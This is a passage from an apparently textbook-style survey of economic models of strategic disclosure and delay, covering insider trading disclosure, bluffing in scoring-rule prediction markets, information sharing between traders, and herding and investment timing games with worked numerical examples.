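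Yan and colleagues also show that she would gain nothing from being able to commit in advance to a certain amount of randomness. That can change if the disclosure shows market makers only a noisy version of her trade.

### When market makers are few

Kyle assumed that competition leaves market makers no profit. *Mandatory Disclosure in Oligopolistic Market Making* (Kim and Choi, 2026) relaxes this assumption and finds that disclosure reduces price impact by a larger proportion when there are fewer market makers. With perfect competition, the price impact in the numerical example falls from 0.01 under continuous undisclosed trading to 0.005. With three market makers, the smallest number the model allows, it falls from 0.02 to 0.0087, and noise traders' losses fall from 20,000 to 8,660, while the insider and the market makers both earn less.

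Kim and Choi tested this prediction using a rule change in August 2002, when American regulators moved the deadline for insiders to report a trade from ten days after the end of the month in which they traded to two business days after the trade. In daily data on 4,046 stocks, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed significantly more for stocks with fewer market makers. The average gap across all stocks was 2.50 per cent both before and after the change, so the evidence comes from the difference between stocks. It supports the predicted effect on trading costs but does not show whether insiders began to randomise.

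### Markets that pay for forecasts

In a prediction market, people trade on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as a forecast. Many markets use an automated market maker that pays traders according to a scoring rule, a formula for grading a forecast once the outcome is known. Each trader replaces the current forecast with her own and earns the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. We use logarithms to base 2, so a trader who moves the forecast from even odds to certainty earns 1 point if she is right.

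A trader who moves only once does best to report her true belief, because her report affects only her own score. If she can trade again later, she may do better by misleading the people who trade in between. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies the simplest case, in which Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. Alice can report honestly at once, hold back, or bluff with a forecast she knows is false.

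Bob trades only once, so he reports honestly. If his report reveals his signal, Alice's final forecast uses everything the two of them know. Their payoffs then add up to a fixed total, the improvement from the initial forecast to the fully informed one. Alice therefore wants Bob's payoff to be as small as possible.

The table gives Alice's expected points in three cases if Bob knows which strategy she is following. In the first two cases, the event has a prior probability of 50 per cent. In the first, Alice and Bob both know whether it will happen. In the second, each has a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, and the two signals are independent given the outcome. In the third, each has privately seen a separate toss of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and the event is that the two tosses match.

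| What the traders know | Alice reports at once | Alice holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Both know the outcome | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Independent signals, each right 80% of the time | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| One coin toss each | 0.03 | 0.97 |

When both know the outcome, whoever reports first earns everything. With the 80 per cent signals, Alice's report leaves Bob with less to add, so she also reports at once. She would not gain by bluffing, because if she reported the opposite of her signal and Bob believed her, she would lose 0.92 points on her first forecast and make back only 0.81 by correcting the market afterwards.

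In the coin example, one toss gives almost no information about whether the two match, but both together determine the answer. If Alice reports her information first, Bob can predict the outcome with certainty and earns nearly all the points. If she withholds it, he reports what little he knows, and she infers his toss and predicts the outcome herself. An honest first report could not be an equilibrium, because she could exploit Bob's trust. If both tosses were heads and she reported as if hers were tails, Bob would be certain that they differed. The logarithmic rule would then give her an unlimited reward for correcting him.

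*The Structure of Signals* (2012) summarises a general result that Yiling Chen and co-authors established in 2010. Honest reporting is an equilibrium when the signals are independent once the outcome is known, as the 80 per cent signals are. If the signals are instead independent before the outcome is known, like the coin tosses, honest reporting is not an equilibrium and traders can profit by bluffing.

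### Substitutes and complements

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, found the condition that separates these cases. The value of a signal is how much it improves someone's expected score. Two signals are substitutes if knowing more about one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. Two copies of the same fact are substitutes, because the second copy adds nothing. Two coin tosses are complements for someone predicting whether they match.

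Alice can reveal part of what she knows, so the condition has to hold for partial information too. Write V(X) for the expected score of someone who knows X, A for Alice's signal, B for Bob's, and A′ for any blurred version of A. The signals are what Chen and Waggoner call strong substitutes if

V(A′ and B) − V(A′) ≥ V(A and B) − V(A)

for every A′, and if the same holds with the roles of A and B exchanged. The left-hand side is what Bob can earn after Alice reveals only A′, and the right-hand side is what he can earn after she reveals everything. If the inequality holds, partial silence never reduces his earnings. Reversing it gives the condition for strong complements.

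Chen and Waggoner extend this to any number of traders and any order of trading. They assume that different signals always lead to different forecasts, so traders can infer one another's signals from their reports. If the signals are strict strong substitutes, then in every equilibrium each trader reveals her information before the next newcomer arrives. If they are strict strong complements, everyone waits as long as possible, much as bidders do in some online auctions. The converses also hold. For example, if signals are not strong substitutes, then for some order of trading, no perfect Bayesian equilibrium has everyone reporting early.

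Many signals are neither substitutes nor complements. Suppose Alice knows one fact that Bob also knows and has seen one of the two coin tosses, and the market pays for forecasts of both the fact and the tosses. She should report the shared fact at once and keep the toss to herself.

Anunrojwong and colleagues find her best strategy in such mixed cases by first supposing that she can commit to a rule for revealing her signal, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion. They then prove that the best rule is also part of an equilibrium, up to a negligible error, when she cannot commit. If Bob expected her to use a worse rule, she could switch to the best one without telling him. He would then misread her forecast and earn less than if he had known about the switch, and because their total earnings are fixed, she would earn more. In the earlier entry game, by contrast, being unable to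 commit could lower the actor's payoff.

Whether signals are substitutes also depends on the scoring rule, so a market's designer may sometimes be able to choose a rule that makes everyone report early. Chen and Waggoner show that some sets of signals are not substitutes under any scoring rule.

### Why the last price can still be right

When traders withhold information, the market learns it later, but it isn't necessarily lost. In a market with a fixed end, every trader reports honestly at her last opportunity because she has no later trades that revealing her information could hurt. When Chen and Waggoner's conditions hold, the final forecast is therefore the same whether traders' signals are substitutes or complements. The forecasts before the market closes can still differ, which matters to anyone who has to use one of them.

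Ostrovsky's *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (2012) reached a more general conclusion about final prices. He considered a finite number of strategic traders who can each trade infinitely often before the market closes, in both scoring-rule markets and a version of Kyle's model. For a broad class of securities, which he called separable, the price in every equilibrium approaches the value implied by the traders' pooled information, even if traders bluff or delay.

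In a scoring-rule market, the price cannot settle short of the pooled value, because the market maker can lose only a limited amount. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) gives the limit for the logarithmic rule as the logarithm of the number of outcomes, times a constant that the operator chooses. With two outcomes and our scale, that is 1 point. If the price did settle short of the pooled value, some trader would expect a definite profit from correcting it each time she had a turn. Over infinitely many turns, her expected profits would add up to more than the market maker can lose.

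The argument fails for a security that can leave every trader content with the same wrong price, such as a bet on whether two fair coin tosses match. Whatever Alice and Bob have seen, each thinks a match has an even chance, so neither has a reason to move the price from 0.5. They could work out the answer by telling each other what they saw, but their trades reveal nothing. With the 60 per cent coin, heads and tails lead to slightly different forecasts, which is enough for their trades to reveal what they saw.

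Ostrovsky's theorem applies to every equilibrium but does not guarantee that one exists. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) noted that it was an open question whether prediction markets always have a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The theorem also gives no date by which the price must be accurate, so it allows long periods in which traders hide what they know.

### Telling other traders directly

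Traders can also share information directly, and *Revealing information* (Allmis, Pin and Vega Redondo, 2026) shows that an insider should sometimes tell a competitor what she knows. In the model, one trader learns the value of an asset and decides whether to share it with the traders she is connected to. She can keep silent but cannot lie. All the traders then place their orders at the same time. There is no noise trading, so without the option of sharing, the price would reveal the value exactly.

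Let r be the number of shares the traders together could buy before the price reached the asset's true value. A negative r means the asset is overpriced and they should sell. Suppose there are two traders, and r, in thousands of shares, has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. In equilibrium, the informed trader shares her information when r is between 2.3 and 11.5, which happens about a third of the time. If she says nothing, the other trader estimates r at 11.5 and buys 3.8 thousand shares.

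An informed trader gains by sharing moderately disappointing news because her competitor then buys less. If r is 5, an uninformed competitor buys too much and pushes up the price. If she tells him, he cuts his order to 1.7 thousand and her profit rises from 0.3 to 2.8, in units that depend on how strongly the price responds to orders. If r is 20, she would earn 44 by sharing but 65 by staying silent and buying heavily while he buys little. She also stays silent if the news is very bad, so that she can sell while he is still buying.

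Sharing can make the price less informative to outsiders. Suppose outsiders see that the two traders have bought 2.5 thousand shares in total. Either r was 3.75 and both traders knew it, or r was 1.2 and only one did. The price is the same in both cases, so outsiders cannot tell which value is correct. Sharing also lowers the price, at the expense of the asset's original owners.

Allmis and colleagues predict that traders who can choose their connections will form closed groups in which every member is connected to every other. The traders most likely to receive information form the first group. They stop admitting members when the next candidate's information would help them less than the extra competition would hurt them.

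## Solving for delay when many agents can wait

Informed traders hold back because revealing what they know would reduce their later profits, and Rasmusen and Yoon's informed firm waited to prevent imitation. Many people who postpone a decision have no reason to hide what they know, but their delay still withholds information. In a recession, a firm may put off building a plant just to see whether other firms build, and it would lose nothing if they knew everything it knew. Others who see it do nothing cannot tell whether it has no good news or has good news and is waiting, so they learn less from watching it.

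Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, solve a game in which players wait only to learn. As in the standard model, no player's payoff depends on what the others do, but delay can still cancel everything the players would gain by watching one another.

### Investing now or waiting one period

The state is High or Low. Some of the N players have an opportunity to invest, and each knows only whether she has one. Opportunities are more common in the High state, so having one is a favourable private signal. In each period, every player with an unused opportunity either invests, which is irreversible and visible to all, or waits. A payoff received next period is worth δ times the same payoff now, where δ is less than 1. A player who never invests earns nothing.

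Let V be the expected payoff from investing now, given everything the player has seen. Suppose every other player with an opportunity invests this period with probability λ. A player who waits will see some number k of them invest, which changes her expected payoff from investing to V(k). She will then invest only if V(k) is positive, so waiting is worth

δW(λ) = δ × the sum over k of Pr(k) × max[V(k), 0]

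The average of V(k) is V, so W(λ) exceeds V only if she would decide not to invest after seeing some values of k. When W(λ) exceeds V, it rises with λ, because a higher λ makes the number of investors more informative about the number of opportunities.

The formula treats next period as the player's last chance to invest, although she could wait again. Chamley and Gale prove that it still gives the right answer, a result known as the one-step property. If investing is profitable after she sees k, some players must invest, because if they all waited they would learn nothing and lose time. Investing is therefore among her best choices, and she can expect V(k). If investing is unprofitable after k, nobody invests, so no new information appears and investment ends for good.

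After any history, one of three cases applies:

1. If V ≤ 0, nobody invests, now or later.
2. If V ≥ δW(1), everyone with an opportunity invests at once, because even learning exactly how many opportunities there are would not justify the delay.
3. Otherwise, each player invests with the probability λ at which V = δW(λ).

Since W rises with λ, only one value of λ satisfies the condition in case 3. The game therefore has a single symmetric equilibrium, meaning one in which players in the same position follow the same strategy.

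### Two investors

Suppose there are two players and the states are equally likely. A player has an opportunity with probability 0.7 in the High state and 0.3 in the Low state. Investing costs 0.6 and returns 1 in the High state and nothing in the Low state. The discount factor δ is 0.9.

A player with an opportunity gives High a 70 per cent chance, so V is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. She gives the other player a 58 per cent chance of having an opportunity too. She would expect to gain 0.245 from investing if she knew that he had one, and to lose 0.10 if she knew that he did not, because the two signals would cancel out. Finding out before deciding would be worth 0.58 × 0.245 = 0.142, or 0.128 after a period's delay. Since this is more than 0.10, the players cannot both be certain to invest immediately, and case 3 applies.

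The table shows what waiting is worth to her for different values of λ. Investing now is always worth 0.10.

| Chance that he invests if he can (λ) | Her belief in High if he does not invest | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.090 |
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.090 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.090 |
| 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.128 |

When λ is below about 0.70, she would still invest after seeing him do nothing, so waiting cannot improve her decision. Above that point, she invests only if he does, and waiting is worth 0.128λ. The value of waiting equals 0.10 when λ is about 0.78, so in equilibrium each player with an opportunity invests at once about 78 per cent of the time.

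If neither player invests in the first period, a player who waited lowers her belief in High to 58 per cent. That is too low to justify the cost of 0.6, so neither ever invests. When both have opportunities, this happens about 5 per cent of the time, and each then misses an investment with an expected payoff of 0.245.

### Why delay uses up the gain

Each player with an opportunity expects to earn 0.10 in this equilibrium. She would expect the same in the hidden-action benchmark, where neither player could see the other and she would invest at once, so being able to observe each other doesn't raise the players' expected payoffs.

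This follows because a player who mixes between investing and waiting must find the two equally good, and the payoff from investing immediately depends only on what she already knows. If waiting were better, fewer players would invest in the first period, which would leave less to learn by waiting, until waiting was no longer better.

In the example, a player who waits does not invest if she sees no investment. Investing in that case would lose her 0.020 on average. She sees no investment 55 per cent of the time, so waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.011. Waiting also delays an expected payoff of 0.111 by one period, which reduces its value by 0.011.

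Greater patience does not help, since if δ rises to 0.99, players invest at once only 71 per cent of the time and still expect 0.10. Faster reactions have the same effect, because a shorter period brings δ closer to 1. In the example, players all invest at once only if δ is below 0.704. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, they would have to take more than three and a half years to react to one another. Nica (2011), in *Herding with endogeneous timing of decision*, explains that investment continues only if at least one player invests in every period, so it ends within N periods. When periods are very short, investment therefore ends almost at once, and it may have collapsed even though investing was worthwhile.

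The gain disappears completely only if players in the same position behave alike. *Dynamic Equilibrium Bunching* (Wang, 2011) studies equilibria in which they behave differently. In one such equilibrium of the two-player example, the first player invests at once if she has an opportunity, and the second waits to see what she does. The first player's expected payoff is 0.10 and the second's is 0.128. The first would gain nothing by waiting too, because the second would then never invest, taking her inaction as proof that she had no opportunity.

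With more players, a small group decides in each period, and everyone knows its size. The others can therefore count the good and bad signals by seeing how many invest. Wang proves that every such equilibrium leaves the first group as well off as in the symmetric equilibrium and everyone else better off. If players are patient enough, the groups shrink to one person. In the least efficient of these equilibria, players then make the same choices as in the standard model with a fixed order. In the most efficient, they never herd on investing.

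These equilibria require players to agree on who goes first, although everyone would rather go later. Wang suggests that small differences in patience or costs could help them coordinate. Even then, they may reveal too little information. In a two-period version, the group that goes first is never larger than the size that would maximise total payoffs, and it is too small when there are many players, because its members ignore the value of their decisions to everyone else.

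### Adding more players

In the symmetric equilibrium, adding players eventually has no effect on how much information comes out in each period. Each player becomes less likely to invest, and the expected number of investors approaches a fixed limit. With the same costs and signals as before, a player with an opportunity invests in the first period 78 per cent of the time when there are two players, but only about 0.13 per cent of the time when there are a thousand. With either a thousand or a million players, the expected number of investors in the first period is about 0.94 in the High state and 0.40 in the Low state.

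The next table shows what happens after the first period in a large population. The beliefs are those of a player who has an opportunity and waited.

| First-period investors | Chance in High | Chance in Low | Belief in High | What the others do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 67% | 0.58 | never invest |
| 1 | 37% | 27% | 0.76 | mix again |
| 2 | 17% | 5% | 0.88 | mix again |
| 3 or more | 7% | 1% | 0.95 or higher | all invest at once |

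Players randomise between investing and waiting as long as their belief is between 0.60 and about 0.94. Above that range, a player would not wait another period even to learn the state with certainty. A large economy therefore has a period in which very few players invest, after which investment either surges or collapses. Three investors out of a million can set off the surge. If nobody invests in the first period, investment ends, even though hundreds of thousands of players have favourable signals.

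Chamley and Gale show that when the population is large and players are very patient, they almost never invest in the Low state, because they wait until they are nearly sure. But they also miss good opportunities. A player who always invested in the High state and never in the Low state would expect 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. She expects only 0.10, so she invests in about 36 per cent of the cases in which the state is High, and investment collapses in the other 64 per cent.

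Players can also invest too much. In the two-player game in *Rational exuberance* (Heidhues and Melissas, 2012), too many types invest early after very good public news. *Delays*, a chapter of Chamley's book *Rational Herds* (2003), shows that waiting games generally have several equilibria, some with a rush of activity and others with long delays. In the 1994 model, one player's investing always makes waiting more attractive to the others, but in other settings it can encourage them to invest as well, so expectations of a rush or a delay can be self-fulfilling.

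### The best-informed player goes first

Chamley and Gale's players all have equally good information, so nothing determines who should move first. Zhang (1997), in *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades*, lets signals vary in accuracy and assumes that each player privately knows the accuracy of her own. The player with the most accurate signal moves first, because she has the least to learn from others and payoffs shrink with delay. The less accurate a player's signal, the longer she is prepared to wait.

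When someone moves after a long pause, the others infer that her signal was the most accurate and copy her immediately, which creates a sudden cascade. Her action reveals what she believes, but the others' signals remain hidden. The initial wait also wastes time, since it serves only to identify the best-informed player and would be unnecessary if everyone already knew who she was.

Here a single action can start a cascade, because the leader's signal outweighs any one follower's. For example, two options might be equally likely to be right at the outset, with the leader's signal right 80 per cent of the time and a follower's right 70 per cent of the time. A follower whose signal contradicts the leader's choice would still give that choice a 63 per cent chance of being right.

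Whether a 63 per cent chance is good enough depends on the cost of investing. In *Strategic delay and information cascades*, Cartwright (2015) corrected Zhang's analysis on this point, showing that the cascade occurs only if the cost of investing is relatively extreme and that players still delay in the revised equilibrium.

### Forecasts that cluster without herding

Signals remain hidden in the investment models partly because a player can only invest or wait. In *Endogenous Timing and the Clustering of Agents' Decisions* (Gul and Lundholm, 1995), a player chooses from a continuous range of actions, so her choice can reveal exactly what she knows.

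Suppose two players each privately learn a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each wants to forecast the sum of the two numbers accurately and soon, and delay reduces a player's payoff more if their number is higher. In equilibrium, the player with the higher number forecasts first.

If the numbers are 0.8 and 0.3, the first player forecasts once she can infer from the second player's silence that his number is below 0.8. She expects it to be 0.4, so she forecasts 1.2. He works out her number from her forecast and forecasts 1.1, which is correct. If they had forecast simultaneously at the start, each would have assumed that the other's number was 0.5, and their forecasts would have been 1.3 and 0.8.

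Because the players could choose when to act, their forecasts ended up much closer together. The second player used everything both of them knew, though an outsider might think he had copied the first. The first player also gained from waiting, since she learned something about his number from his silence. Gul and Lundholm find that, for a large class of delay costs, the most extreme information comes out first in this way.

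No signal is wasted here, so the remaining loss comes from delay. Players can reduce the delay and raise their total payoff by behaving differently from one another, as in Wang's model.

### Paying to learn

In the models so far, players receive their signals for free, but oil companies pay for seismic surveys, and venture capitalists spend time investigating startups. In *Strategic investment evaluation*, Kirpalani and Madsen (2023) study two firms that can each pay to search for one private signal about a project. More intensive search costs more and finds the signal sooner. Each firm sees when the other invests, but not whether it is searching or what it has found.

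The signals and costs in the two-investor example fit their assumptions. One good signal makes investing worthwhile, but one good and one bad signal together do not. A firm with a good signal therefore has a reason to wait and learn another firm's signal, which is worth up to 0.042 to it in the example.

There are exactly three equilibria. In the symmetric one, both firms search as fast as they can and invest as soon as they get a good signal. As time passes without an investment, each becomes more pessimistic about what the other has found, and at a fixed date both give up. Neither firm delays an investment or saves on research by relying on the other.

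In the other two equilibria, one firm leads and the other follows. The leader searches until it gets a signal, and invests at once if the signal is good. When research is cheap, the follower also searches, but after a good signal it waits to see what the leader does before investing. It spends longer searching than it would in the symmetric equilibrium. When research is expensive, the follower leaves the searching to the leader. At intermediate costs, it first delays investing and later stops searching.

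In every equilibrium, the first investment proves that the firm making it had a good signal. If the other firm has no signal yet, it either invests immediately or, if it is patient enough, does its own research first.

Firms produce more information early in the symmetric equilibrium, and more later when there is a leader and a follower. Total payoffs are therefore higher with a leader and a follower if firms are patient, and higher in the symmetric equilibrium if they are impatient and research is expensive enough. Kirpalani and Madsen compare equilibria in which signals are private throughout, so their results do not show whether making signals public would help.

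### When the first investor reveals the state

In 1929, the German physician Werner Forssmann pushed a thin tube through a vein in his arm and into his own heart. Others had developed the method and tested it on animals decades earlier, but doctors generally believed it would kill a person. Forssmann's experiment showed it was safe. *Who goes first?* (Wagner, 2018) uses this case to introduce a model in which the first person to act reveals the state to everyone else.

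Waiting is more valuable in such a model because it offers certainty, and not just another person's opinion. Suppose two people with no private signals can invest in a project that earns 1 with probability 0.7 and loses 1 otherwise. The first to invest expects 0.4. The other sees the result and invests only if it is good, so he expects 0.7. In a symmetric equilibrium, each invests at a random time, at the rate β that makes leading as good as waiting:

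0.4 = 0.7 × β/(β + r)

where r is the discount rate. If r is 10 per cent a year, β is about 0.13 a year and the first investment comes after 3.75 years on average. Each person expects 0.4, the same as if nobody else existed, so delay has again used up the whole gain from observation. If one of them had volunteered at once, their payoffs would have been 0.4 and 0.7.

When signals are private, a person's inaction also makes others more pessimistic about what she knows. Someone may invest immediately if a cascade can form, but Wagner proves that every robust equilibrium involves delay if one cannot. When people are about equally well informed, they all become pessimistic over time, their beliefs converge, and they invest too little.

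When one person's signal is much more accurate, the less informed person tends to go first, the opposite of what happens in Zhang's model. The better-informed person may have very strong evidence that the project is good, and she will then keep waiting only if she expects the other to act soon, so he must invest at a higher rate. Because he was more likely to act, his inaction reveals more about his signal than her inaction reveals about hers. He therefore remains less informed and keeps investing at the higher rate.

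In the long run, the less informed person invests if nobody else has, whatever the state. The better-informed person becomes less and less likely to invest, even though she still expects to profit. There can then be too much investment, and the less informed person bears most of the loss. In Zhang's model, by contrast, followers see only the leader's choice, which can add little to what a well-informed player already knows.

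### Keeping bad news private

Klein and Wagner (2018), in *Strategic Investment and Learning with Private Information*, ask whether people would do better if everyone's signals were public. In their model, two drug companies decide when to start selling a substance that is either safe or harmful. If it is harmful, an accident eventually reveals this and ends all sales, and the company responsible pays a heavy fine. Each company therefore wants the other to go first. Even after entering, a company benefits if the other enters too, because the other may be the one that has the accident and pays the fine.

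Suppose each company earns 1 a year from selling, the fine is 20 and the discount rate is 10 per cent. If the substance is harmful, each company selling it has accidents at a rate of 0.1 a year. The companies would maximise their joint profit by both entering immediately whenever the substance has more than a 25 per cent chance of being safe. But if they share the same information, both enter immediately only if that chance is at least 40 per cent. Between 30 and 40 per cent, each waits for the other and enters at a random time, and below 30 per cent neither enters.

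Now suppose the chance that the substance is safe starts at 45 per cent and each company has a signal that is right 54 per cent of the time. One bad signal lowers the chance to 41 per cent and two lower it to 37. If the signals are public, both companies know when both are bad, which happens about a quarter of the time. They then wait an average of ten months for one of them to enter, and the other follows 14 months later. If the signals are private, a company with a bad signal still puts the chance at 41 per cent, and there is an equilibrium in which both companies enter immediately whatever their signals. They are better off on average than with public signals because neither learns that the other also has a bad signal.

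A company may also enter early to hide bad news. If waiting would reveal its bad signal and discourage the other company from entering, the first company has a reason to invest at once and appear optimistic. Klein and Wagner call this "encouragement through signaling". It is a distortion, but it can raise total profit because the companies would otherwise wait too long.

Private information is provably at least as good as public information when the initial chance of safety is high enough and signals are weak enough, and it is strictly better over part of that range. With more accurate signals, companies may enter when they should not. In the example, if signals were right 80 per cent of the time, two bad ones would lower the chance of safety to 5 per cent, and companies that entered without knowing this would lose.

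The direction of the distortion depends on what each player wants the other to do. Klein and Wagner contrast their model with one by Décamps and Mariotti (2004), in which players privately know their own costs of investing. In that model, a player delays to persuade the other that her costs are high, so that he will invest first.

### Visible choices and private results

In Klein and Wagner's model, the results of investing are public because a company cannot easily hide either an accident or an accident-free year. When results are private, players must infer them from what others do next. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) study two players who take turns choosing between a safe option, which pays nothing, and a risky one. Trying the risky option always costs something, and it sometimes pays off if the option is good but never if it is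 bad. A player who has had one success therefore knows that the risky option is good and keeps choosing it.

If results are public, the players experiment too little, because each ignores the value of her results to the other. Suppose the risky option is good with probability one half, each attempt costs 1, and an attempt pays 4 half the time if the option is good. With a discount factor of 0.9 from each player's turn to her next, the players give up after three failures in total, although giving up after four would maximise their joint payoff.

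Private results change this because a player who has failed can try again and look as though she has succeeded. The other player then becomes more optimistic and may try the risky option himself, and she can learn from what he does afterwards. If she chose the safe option, she would reveal that all her attempts had failed. In the example, a player experimenting alone would stop once she gave the risky option less than a 15 per cent chance of being good. If another attempt would lead her partner to try the risky option too, she would continue until that chance fell to 12 per cent.

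Her partner knows that she has this motive, so he does not treat her persistence as proof of success. But he cannot rule success out, so he stays more optimistic than if he had seen her fail. Renault and colleagues prove that players always experiment at least as much as they would if results were public. If the risky option is bad, they still stop eventually. Each player comes to expect the other to persist regardless of results, so they stop learning from each other's persistence and quit because of their own failures.

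If neither player randomises and both hold reasonable beliefs after unexpected moves, they experiment at least as much as would be best for them jointly, and at most twice as much. In the example, they make between four and eight attempts before giving up. Privacy can therefore correct the shortage of experiments, but it can also lead players to waste money on too many. However, equilibria without randomisation do not always exist.

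Other models give different answers depending on what players can do with their private results. Klein and Wagner cite a 2013 paper by Rosenberg and co-authors in which a player who switches to the safe option can never return. Public results are always better there, because a player who has left no longer cares what her partner does and so has no reason to encourage him. They also cite Heidhues and co-authors (2015), who let players talk freely. Private results are never a disadvantage in that model, because players can reproduce any equilibrium with public results by telling each other what happened, and can also delay telling.

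## Computing equilibria with many agents and repeated moves

Chamley and Gale could solve their waiting game because each player can treat the next period as her last chance to invest. This simplification doesn't work for most groups of people who observe one another and act repeatedly. An agent's best action depends on what she thinks the others have seen, what they will infer from her choice, and what she will learn from their responses, and each of the others faces the same problem.

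A perfect Bayesian equilibrium must specify what everyone does and believes after every possible history. Three agents who each choose between two actions can produce about 134 million different histories in nine rounds. Working backwards from the last round is not enough alone, because the best action there depends on agents' beliefs, which depend on strategies from earlier rounds that have not yet been calculated. Gale and Kariv, who studied a model of this kind in 2003, called the difficulty "massive even in the case of three persons".

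### A public rule and a private input

Vasal and Anastasopoulos (2022), in *A Framework for Studying Decentralized Bayesian Learning with Strategic Agents*, make the problem smaller by splitting each agent's strategy into two parts. Everyone has seen the same actions and can calculate the same social belief, which here covers both the state and what each agent may privately know. Everyone can then use the social belief to work out a rule for each agent that gives her action for each private belief she might hold. The agent applies this rule to her actual private belief, which only she knows.

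In a structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the rule depends on the history only through the social belief, so one can solve for the rules one belief at a time.

Let π be the social belief, x the agent's private belief and γ the rule that observers expect her to follow. In equilibrium, for every x,

γ(x) = the action a that maximises [payoff now from a + V(F(π, γ, a), x)]

Here F(π, γ, a) is the social belief after observers see action a, and V is the agent's continuation value. Both terms are averages over what she does not yet know. The calculation works backwards from the last period, finding rules in each period that satisfy this condition for every possible social belief. It then follows these rules forwards from the initial belief to obtain the strategies.

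The rule γ appears on both sides of the equation, so a solution is a rule that an agent wants to follow when observers expect her to follow it. In the earlier entry example with g = 0.5, following the signal is not a solution, because an actor with a high signal would choose L to keep the rival out. Always choosing L is a solution if the rival would enter after an unexpected H.

F always uses the expected rule, even when the agent is considering a different one, because deviating can change her action but not how others interpret it. If F used the rule she was considering, the calculation would treat observers as if they could see her change her strategy.

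Vasal and Anastasopoulos's method can find every structured equilibrium, but it misses equilibria in which agents respond to details of the history that do not affect the social belief. For example, agents might punish someone for an action that revealed nothing. The equations may also have no solution, and any solution depends on the beliefs one assumes observers hold after an unexpected move.

The method describes an information cascade as a set of social beliefs at which every agent ignores her private belief, now and in all later periods. Vasal and Anastasopoulos apply this to a team whose members repeatedly decide whether to invest in it. The return depends on everyone's ability, and each member gets a new private signal about her own ability in every period. A cascade is certain to begin eventually. After that, each member goes on to learn her own ability perfectly, but the others learn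 nothing more about it because her choices no longer depend on it.

### Buying or waiting when called

Even a social belief can be too complicated to use in computing equilibria. *Do Informational Cascades Happen with Non-myopic Agents?* (Bistritz, Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2019) studies a case in which two whole numbers can replace the belief.

A product is good or bad with equal probability, and each of N players has one private signal about it. In each turn, one randomly chosen player either buys the product and leaves, or waits in the hope of being chosen again. Her payoff from buying is 1 if the product is good and −1 if it is bad. Each turn of delay multiplies the payoff by δ. As in Chamley and Gale's game, players wait only to learn.

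With two possible signals and two actions, there are four possible rules. A player can always buy, always wait, buy only on a high signal, or buy only on a low one. The last is never worth using. Of the other three, only the third reveals anything about her signal, and we call it following the signal.

All signals are equally accurate, so the social belief about the product depends only on the lead, the number of high signals revealed so far minus the number of low ones. The players also need to know how many of them have nothing left to reveal, because their signals are already public or because they have bought. These two numbers summarise the history. A player called to act also considers only her own signal and whether the others already know it. With 11 players, this reduces the number of cases to solve from about 8 billion to a few thousand.

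The lead can be wrong if a player has deviated. If a player with a high signal waits when the others expect her to follow it, they count her signal as low. Only she knows that the true lead is two higher, and she uses the correct figure in her next decision.

The table shows what a player expects to earn by buying at once when signals are right 70 per cent of the time and the others do not yet know her signal. The last column gives her rule in one equilibrium.

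| Lead of high signals | Payoff from buying, high signal | Payoff from buying, low signal | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.40 | −0.85 | wait |
| −1 | 0 | −0.69 | follow the signal |
| 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 | follow the signal |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | follow the signal |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.40 | buy |

These are the choices myopic players would make, given a suitable rule for breaking ties, and they lead to the same cascades as in the standard model. Bistritz and colleagues prove that this is an equilibrium however patient the players are. At a lead of 2, a player with a low signal would learn nothing by waiting for more evidence before buying, because everyone else called at that lead will buy regardless of their signals.

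### Large groups of impatient players

Other equilibria can exist in which players reveal more, but this makes little difference in a large group. For any fixed δ below 1, the probability of a cascade approaches 1 as the number of players grows, and very few players reveal their signals before it starts. In a group of N players, for example, the number who do so is almost certain to be less than log N.

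The proof relies on the fact that a player who waits can never expect more than δ, since her best outcome is a payoff of 1 one turn later. Once the lead is high enough, even a player with a low signal expects more than δ from buying, so everyone buys. With 70 per cent signals and δ = 0.9, this happens at a lead of 5 at the latest, for any number of players. At a lead of −2, everyone waits. Each revealed signal moves the lead up or down by one, so in a large group the lead soon reaches one of these limits.

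The result depends on the model discounting payoffs by turn. In a group of a thousand, a player who waits is called again after a thousand turns on average. If δ is 0.9 per turn, a payoff at her next call is worth less than 1 per cent of the same payoff now. At a lead of 2, a player with a low signal therefore buys, for an expected payoff of 0.40. On average, at most about three and a half players reveal their signals before a cascade begins, as in the standard model. The theorem does not cover large groups whose members can act as often as members of small groups.

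### Small groups of very patient players

If the number of players is fixed and δ is close enough to 1, there is also an equilibrium in which players keep following their signals when the lead is 2 or more. They stop only when the signals still hidden could no longer turn the lead negative. With 11 players, a buying cascade therefore begins only once six high signals, a majority, are public.

Suppose there are 11 players and each signal is correct 70 per cent of the time. If the product is bad, a buying cascade begins about 15 per cent of the time in the myopic equilibrium and about 4 per cent in the patient one. If the product is good, a waiting cascade begins 15 per cent of the time in the myopic equilibrium and 17 per cent in the patient one.

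Patience helps with bad products but not with good ones because players reveal low signals by waiting and high signals by buying. At a lead of 2, a patient player with a low signal is willing to wait, which warns the others. At a lead of −2, a player with a high signal could encourage the others only by buying, and she would lose 0.40 on average by doing so. She would then leave the market, so she could not benefit from anything they revealed afterwards.

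If players don't discount at all, there is an equilibrium in which buying cascades never occur when the product is bad, though waiting cascades can still occur when it is good. Patience can therefore improve learning, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the myopic equilibrium still exists.

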